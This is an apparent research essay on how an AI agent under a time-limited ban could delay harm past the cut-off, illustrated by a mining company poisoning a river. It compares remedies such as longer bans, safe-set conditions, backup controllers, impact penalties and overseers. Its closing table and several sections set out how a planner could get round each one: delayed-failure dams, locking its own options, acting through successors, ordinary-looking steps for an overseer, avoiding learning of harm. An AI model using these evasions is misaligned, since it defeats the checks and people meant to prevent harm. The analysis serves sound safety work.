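U(T) is a score for the state of the world at time T, with a fixed minimum and maximum, and λ is the penalty for each unit of time. Waiting can raise the score by at most the difference between the maximum and the minimum, so the agent will never choose a T later than that difference divided by λ.

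Suppose U is the value of the ore the company has extracted, from 0 to 100, and the penalty is 6 units per year. Plan A scores 60 − 18 = 42. Waiting for the ten-year ban to end and mining the rich seam in year 11 scores 100 − 66 = 34, so the agent chooses A. With a penalty of 4 units per year, waiting would score 56 and A only 48. The yearly penalty has to be above 5 to prevent the delay, and designers who didn't know the payoffs would have to guess it. No penalty prevents D, which takes as long as A and yields ore worth more.

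The proposal penalizes the agent for the real time it uses rather than for computing steps, so the agent can't lower the penalty just by delegating work to another machine. It's less clear what happens after T. An agent that isn't sure whether T has passed will keep acting as if it hasn't, because its actions affect its score only if T hasn't passed. Designers could add a reward for being switched off at T, but "switched off" would have to cover any successors the agent had built, which is hard to define without relying on human judgement.

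### Making the ban longer

A ban is long enough to deter a far-sighted agent if the agent would lose more by waiting for it to end than by giving up the harmful plan. In the mining example, waiting would have to lose the agent more than 36.5 units.

Suppose the harmless plan pays a in year s, and the harmful plan pays b whenever the agent carries it out. Harm in year t is worth more than the harmless plan when:

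t < s + ln(b/a) / ln(1/γ)

The table shows the last year in which causing harm is still advantageous, and the ban must cover that year to remove the advantage. The ordinary seam yields 60 in year 3, as before.

| Discount factor | Rich seam pays 100 | Rich seam pays 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Year 12 | Year 34 |
| 0.97 | Year 19 | Year 55 |
| 0.99 | Year 53 | Year 163 |
| 0.999 | Year 513 | Year 1,611 |

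An agent that doesn't discount will wait for any ban to end. The table also assumes that the company can mine only one seam. If it can mine both and preparing the harmful project costs 5 units today, harm as late as year 98 is still worthwhile, even with a discount factor of 0.97.

Discounting doesn't help against D, because the payoff comes in year 3 however long the ban lasts. A longer ban only means the company needs a longer-lasting dam. Suppose each extra year the dam must last adds 2 units to its cost of 20. An agent whose goal ends in year 10 would then abandon D once the ban ran through year 22. But if a deep shaft could hold the waste for a thousand years at the same price, even a very long ban wouldn't help.

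Longer bans also cover more accidental harm. If a drive today leads to a child being conceived, that child could be driving in about seventeen years. The nineteen-year ban that the mining example requires would therefore begin to cover the remote traffic deaths in MacAskill and Mogensen's paralysis argument.

### Requiring a safe state at the cut-off

Designers could keep the original cut-off and add a terminal condition, a requirement on the state of the world when the agent reaches the cut-off. The natural choice is to require a state from which harm can still be avoided. Fink used such a condition to stop his controller from reaching a point where it had no permitted plan.

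Control engineers express this with a control-invariant set. A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted action leads to another state in the set. A controller that starts inside can therefore stay inside forever. In Fink's example, an object moving towards the limit at a whole-number speed v can still stop in time if:

position + 0.025 × v × (v + 1) ≤ 10

Under full braking, the object moves forward by 0.05 × v and slows by 1, which leaves the left-hand side of the condition unchanged. An object that satisfies the condition can therefore keep satisfying it until it stops.

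This condition helps the mining company much less. At the end of year 10, an agent following C hasn't touched the rich seam and can still avoid the harm by leaving it alone, so it meets the condition. It then poisons the river in year 12 anyway. D also passes if someone can still repair the dam. The only version that fails is one in which the agent has made the harm irreversible, for instance by burying the site. Fink's controller uses its chance to stop because the limit at 10 never expires, but the mining agent's ban expires just when the agent would need a reason to avoid the harm.

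A stronger condition would require that people could prevent the harm whatever the agent did. Engineers call a set robustly invariant if a controller can keep a system inside it despite any disturbance of a given size. Here, people would be the controller and the agent would be the disturbance. The condition would rule out C if, by year 10, the agent had made itself too powerful to stop. If people could still close the mine, C would pass, and the town's safety would depend on whether they closed it.

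### Why safe sets are hard to compute

Villanueva and Houska (2026) proved in *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* that even checking a proposed set can be very difficult. They studied linear systems, where the next state is Ax + Bu, x is the current state, u is the action, and A and B are fixed tables of numbers. The proposed set, X, is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. It is control invariant if, from every state in X, some permitted action keeps the next state in X.

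If designers list the polytope's corners, a computer can check the set quickly by testing each one, because every other point is a weighted average of corners, and the same weighted average of the corners' actions works at that point. But designers often describe a safe region by its limits, such as a maximum water level and a maximum flow, and a shape with few limits can have an enormous number of corners. A cube in 100 dimensions has 200 sides and about 10^30 corners.

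Villanueva and Houska show that deciding whether a set X is invariant is coNP-complete when X is described by its limits. If X isn't invariant, a short proof consists of one corner and a demonstration that no action works there, but finding that corner is hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can settle every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Computing the largest invariant set within given limits is at least as hard, because comparing the largest invariant set within X to X itself would show whether X is invariant.

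The proof concerns the worst case, and some systems are much easier. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) deals with monotone systems, in which a state that starts lower than another stays lower. It also assumes that any state lower than a safe one is safe, as with the level of a river that might flood. Its method computed safe sets on three-dimensional grids with a billion cells in under 50 milliseconds. A description of a mine, a river and a town would need far more than three dimensions, and might not be monotone.

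Most real systems aren't linear either. Lunardi and colleagues write that nobody can compute these sets exactly for nonlinear systems in general, and that approximate sets lack the usual guarantees. According to *Robust Data-Driven Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Systems* (2025), the problem is even harder when designers have data but no explicit model. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) states that methods that divide possible states into a grid can classify unsafe states as safe.

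An approximation can still be useful if it errs on the side of caution. When Lunardi and colleagues' robot arm can't find a permitted plan, it continues with its last good one, which ends in a state they believe is safe. Meanwhile, a second processor works out how to bring the arm to rest from that state. Lunardi and colleagues prove that the arm never breaks a limit if the approximation includes only safe states, the model is accurate and the second processor finishes in time.

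A simpler option is to accept only states in which nothing is moving. For the mining company, that could mean having no stored waste and no open mine at the cut-off. This condition is easy to check and rules out D, but it also rules out harmless mining that would still be under way in year 10.

### Short checks and a backup controller

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals in which a verifier checks an AI's outputs against a model of the world and a written definition of safety. Critics argue that such guarantees would cover only short periods. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that short-term guarantees can still be useful, and suggests varying the period over which the verifier checks outputs. Shorter periods make the check easier and more reliable. Developers could deploy a system for a limited time, then verify it again and shut it down or switch it to a safe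 mode if it failed.

Repeated checks remove the cut-off that C relies on. In year 12, the agent would need approval for a period that included the poisoning, and the verifier would refuse. D is harder, because a one-year check in year 3 would find no harm within that year.

The post also describes a design with two controllers, an advanced one and a simpler, trusted backup. The verifier checks only whether the backup could still return the system to safety, not whether the advanced controller will always be safe. It may need to look only two steps ahead. If the backup could no longer restore safety after the second step, it takes over after the first. In the mining example, the backup would take control in year 11, at the last chance to repair the dam. If the agent tried to bury the site in year 1, the backup would take over then.

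This works only if designers already know which states the backup can recover from. To recognise that burying the site is irreversible, someone must have worked out that the dam will fail eleven years later and that nobody will be able to reach it. The verifier needs to look only two steps ahead because the definition of a recoverable state already contains the long-term analysis, so designers still face the difficulty of computing safe sets.

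The model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it never understates the danger. An engineer who doesn't know when the dam will fail could use a model in which it might fail in any year from the fifth onwards. According to the post, the approach suits systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood, but is less suitable where safety depends on what particular people do.

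### Charging for the preparation

An impact penalty can make the agent pay when it builds the dam rather than when the dam fails. The usual form is:

reward = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

Here d measures how different the two states are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The choice of baseline, the state the agent is compared with, largely determines how the penalty applies to delayed harm.

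*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) compares three baselines. The first is the state of the world when the agent started, which gives the agent a reason to prevent other people from changing anything, such as by stopping the town from building new houses. The second, the initial inaction baseline, is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The third, the stepwise inaction baseline, is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

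The stepwise baseline misses delayed effects unless designers simulate them when the agent acts. Suppose the simulation reaches year 12 and the penalty for a poisoned river is 30 units. The agent receives this penalty in year 3, which reduces D's payoff to 50, so it chooses A. This works even if the agent's goal ends in year 10.

If the penalty is only 15, D yields 65 and the agent goes ahead. It then has no reason to repair the dam, because it has already taken the penalty and the coming failure is now the default. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a household example of the same problem. An agent must open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, so closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce its penalty.

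They recommend the initial inaction baseline, which compares the house with one where the agent never opened the door, so the agent can avoid the penalty by closing the door. Similarly, the far-sighted mining agent would spend 5 units on repairing the dam in year 11 to avoid a penalty of 15 in year 12. But a penalty imposed only when the harm occurs has no effect on an agent whose goal ends in year 10. That agent would build the dam and neglect it, however large the later penalty was.

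The initial inaction baseline can also reward the agent for undoing its own useful work, which researchers call offsetting. In an example from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to avoid a side-effect penalty.

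Vika suggests rewarding the agent at every step while the vase is intact. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* objects that a continuing reward gives the agent a reason to avoid being shut down after it finishes the task. The reward could also encourage the agent to ignore other harm while the task stays complete, and many tasks have no single moment of completion. The paper concludes that offsetting is still unsolved.

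Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and compares the plan's effects with those of doing nothing for that long. The agent would have a reason to close a door it has opened, but not to reverse changes it made long ago that people might now depend on. They acknowledge that impacts delayed beyond this window would escape the penalty. The window is therefore another cut-off, and the agent has the same reason to build a dam that holds until the window has passed.

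The effect of a penalty also depends on what it measures. Krakovna and colleagues measure how well the agent could still perform other tasks afterwards. If the agent would need n steps to reach some future goal, and an agent that had done nothing would need m, it gets a credit of γ^max(n, m) in a predictable environment. Breaking a vase reduces this credit to zero for any task that needs the vase. But the calculation assumes that the agent would pursue each future task as well as it could. The agent would therefore lose little credit for a weak dam while it could still repair the dam, even if it did not intend to.

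Designers usually choose a value for λ by starting high, where the agent does nothing, and lowering it until the agent does its job. Naiff and Goel warn that the agent may predict long-term effects that its designers don't foresee, so the designers may mistake an unsafe setting for a safe one. Delayed harm makes this mistake more likely, because a one-year trial can't reveal that a dam will fail after twelve years.

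### When the agent can lower its own penalty

Some penalties depend on what the agent could do, not only on what it does. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. An agent can sometimes reduce such a penalty by restricting itself. Suppose a robot is penalised whenever its ability to reach a red button changes. If it blocks its own southward moves for a few turns, it may be able to walk past the button without further penalty. This is a form of time-inconsistency, because the agent is willing to accept a penalty now to limit its later choices.

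The mining agent could use the same trick to delay harm. It could put the valve that releases waste into the river behind a lock that opens in year 11. This would reduce its measured ability to poison the river until the ban ended, without interfering with anything it planned to do before then.

Stuart_Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces the problem to calculating the penalty from the agent's own best possible actions. A penalty based only on the actual and baseline states gives the agent no reason to restrict its actions. But he adds that this distinction depends partly on how the restriction is described. Instead of removing an action from its list, the agent could put itself in a state where the action has no effect, with nearly the same result.

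An agent can also have someone else act for it. Naiff and Goel explain that a limit on the agent's own power needn't limit a second agent it builds or a person it persuades. Simulating future effects might help. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that designers could choose the measured goals so that the second agent would achieve at least one of them while its creator did nothing. The simulation would then detect the difference and penalise the creator for building the second agent.

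### A random or gradual end

If the agent doesn't know when the ban will end, it can't time its harm precisely, but it may find waiting more attractive. Suppose the ban has a 10 per cent chance of ending at the close of each year, so it lasts ten years on average, and the agent can see when it ends. The rich seam can't yield anything before year 3. A plan to mine it in the first permitted year is worth 73.8 units today, compared with 71.5 under a fixed ten-year ban, because discounting makes the gain from an early end larger than the loss from a late one.

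Hiding the ban's end date from the agent works better. If the agent must be at least 95 per cent sure that the ban has ended, it can't cause harm until year 30. The rich seam would then be worth only 40.1 today, so the agent would choose A. The random date helps only because it has the same effect as a longer ban, so designers could get the same result by announcing a ban through year 29.

Ending a ban gradually also mostly recreates the problem. Krakovna and colleagues interpret a discount factor as the probability that a task continues for another step. By the same reasoning, if a ban has a 90 per cent chance of remaining in force each year, a penalty that applies only during the ban has an average weight of 0.90^n after n years. A far-sighted agent could eventually outwait this fading penalty, unless its tolerance for harm was exactly zero.

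Designers could also choose the length of a simulation at random, so that an agent could not be sure of escaping the penalty by delaying a harm. In a comment on her post, Vika suggests something similar for a different reason, to make the penalty easier to use in training. If the simulation has a 90 per cent chance of continuing for each further year, it will reach a harm twelve years away 28 per cent of the time, and a harm fifty years away about 0.5 per cent of the time. The penalty for the harm fifty years away would therefore have to be nearly 200 times as large to have the same average effect as a penalty that was certain to apply.

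Ending the ban at a random time removes the advantage of late-benefit harm if the same event also ends the agent's rewards. For example, designers could lift the ban only when they permanently shut the agent down and stop counting its reward. Whenever the shutdown came, the agent would earn no reward after the ban ended. It could still choose D, because it would collect D's payoff early.

### An overseer who looks further ahead

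Designers can have an overseer who considers the longer term judge each step, as in MONA, instead of giving the agent a longer-term rule. An overseer who cares about the town in year 12 could reject the lease extension that makes C possible and the weak dam that D relies on, whether the benefit came before or after the cut-off.

This depends on the overseer recognising what each step is for. Extending a lease is an ordinary business decision, and a dam that will fail in nine years may look much like one that won't. Asking the agent to explain its plan would help only if the explanation were honest and complete. The overseer also needs the right aims, since approval based on long-term profit would lead even a one-step agent to prepare C.

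Designers could also reduce the agent's freedom to choose among plans that all seem acceptable. If eight dam designs passed inspection, for example, the agent could choose the one that would fail when failure best served its goals. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes checking that a solution is both correct and the only one possible, so that the AI can only give that solution or decline to answer. Few engineering problems have only one acceptable solution, so the post also suggests limiting how much choice remains.

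### Forbidding intended or foreseen harm at any date

Designers could also remove the rule's time limit and forbid any plan that the agent intends to cause harm, or any plan that it foresees will cause harm, no matter when the harm would occur.

A ban on intended harm would allow both C and D, because the company wants the ore and poisoning the water doesn't help it get the ore. The ban would apply if the agent attacked people who might switch it off, because that harm would be useful to the agent.

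A broader rule could forbid the agent from deliberately delaying harm. Designers could compare the agent's chosen plan with the one it would have chosen without a ban, and reject any plan that gives something up just to move harm past the cut-off. This rule would exclude the wait in C and the dam in D without requiring the agent to avoid every remote accident. It would still allow the flood in the farm example, because the water would have arrived late anyway.

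A ban on foreseen harm would cover all of these cases, but it could also paralyze the agent, which the cut-off was meant to prevent. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes a similar problem with impact penalties. In a chaotic environment, almost any action leads to a very different future, and a more capable agent can predict more of the differences. A heavy penalty on those differences would then stop the agent from acting at all.

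A measure that counts every physical change can also weight effects very badly. Naiff and Goel discuss an AI whose actions very slightly unbalance the Earth, which shifts the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. Looking further ahead therefore helps only if the rule also specifies which effects matter.

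One possible solution is to compare probabilities instead of individual futures. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* suggests averaging over all disturbances that the agent doesn't cause. On average, driving to the supermarket barely changes anyone's chance of dying in a crash forty years later, but the weak dam raises the townspeople's chance of being poisoned in year 12 from almost nothing to near certainty. A rule against raising anyone's risk by more than a set amount would allow the trip and forbid the dam. This rule doesn't need a cut-off, and it is close to Unruh's answer to the paralysis argument.

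The rule would still be hard to apply. If an agent could predict traffic well enough to know that a particular trip would lead to a death, designers would have to decide whether to let it ignore that knowledge. For harm in the distant future, the agent's act may change who is born, so there may be no particular person whose risk it has raised.

A rule based on foresight also gives the agent a reason not to learn what harm its plans could cause. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent under an impact penalty has an incentive to alter its own world model so that its plans appear harmless. More simply, the mining agent could avoid investigating how long the dam will last. Designers could require it to investigate, but they would then have to decide how much investigation is enough.

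The table compares the remedies when designers use each one alone.

| Remedy | Late-benefit harm | Early-benefit harm | How a planner could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the goal by the cut-off | Removes the motive | No effect | Accept payment now for preparing later harm |
| Let the agent choose its end time at a price | Prevents it if the price is high enough | No effect if the benefit comes quickly | Leave a successor running |
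| Lengthen the ban | Prevents it if waiting costs more than abstaining | Makes the delay more expensive | Wait longer, or build something that lasts longer |
| Require that harm is still avoidable at the cut-off | No effect if the agent can simply wait | Prevents only harm that is irreversible by then | Leave a way to prevent the harm and don't use it |
| Repeat short checks, with a backup controller | Prevents it while the checks continue | Prevents it if the backup acts in time | Use a slow harm that the model omits |
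| Penalise impact | Discourages it if the penalty is large enough | Discourages it if the penalty arrives before the goal ends | Delay the harm beyond the simulation, or act through someone else |
| End the ban randomly or gradually | Prevents it if the agent's rewards end at the same time | At most, acts like a longer ban | Watch for the end, or wait until the penalty is small |
| Have an overseer judge each step | Prevents what the overseer recognises | Prevents what the overseer recognises | Use steps that look ordinary |
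| Forbid foreseen harm at any date | Prevents it | Prevents it | Avoid learning about the harm |
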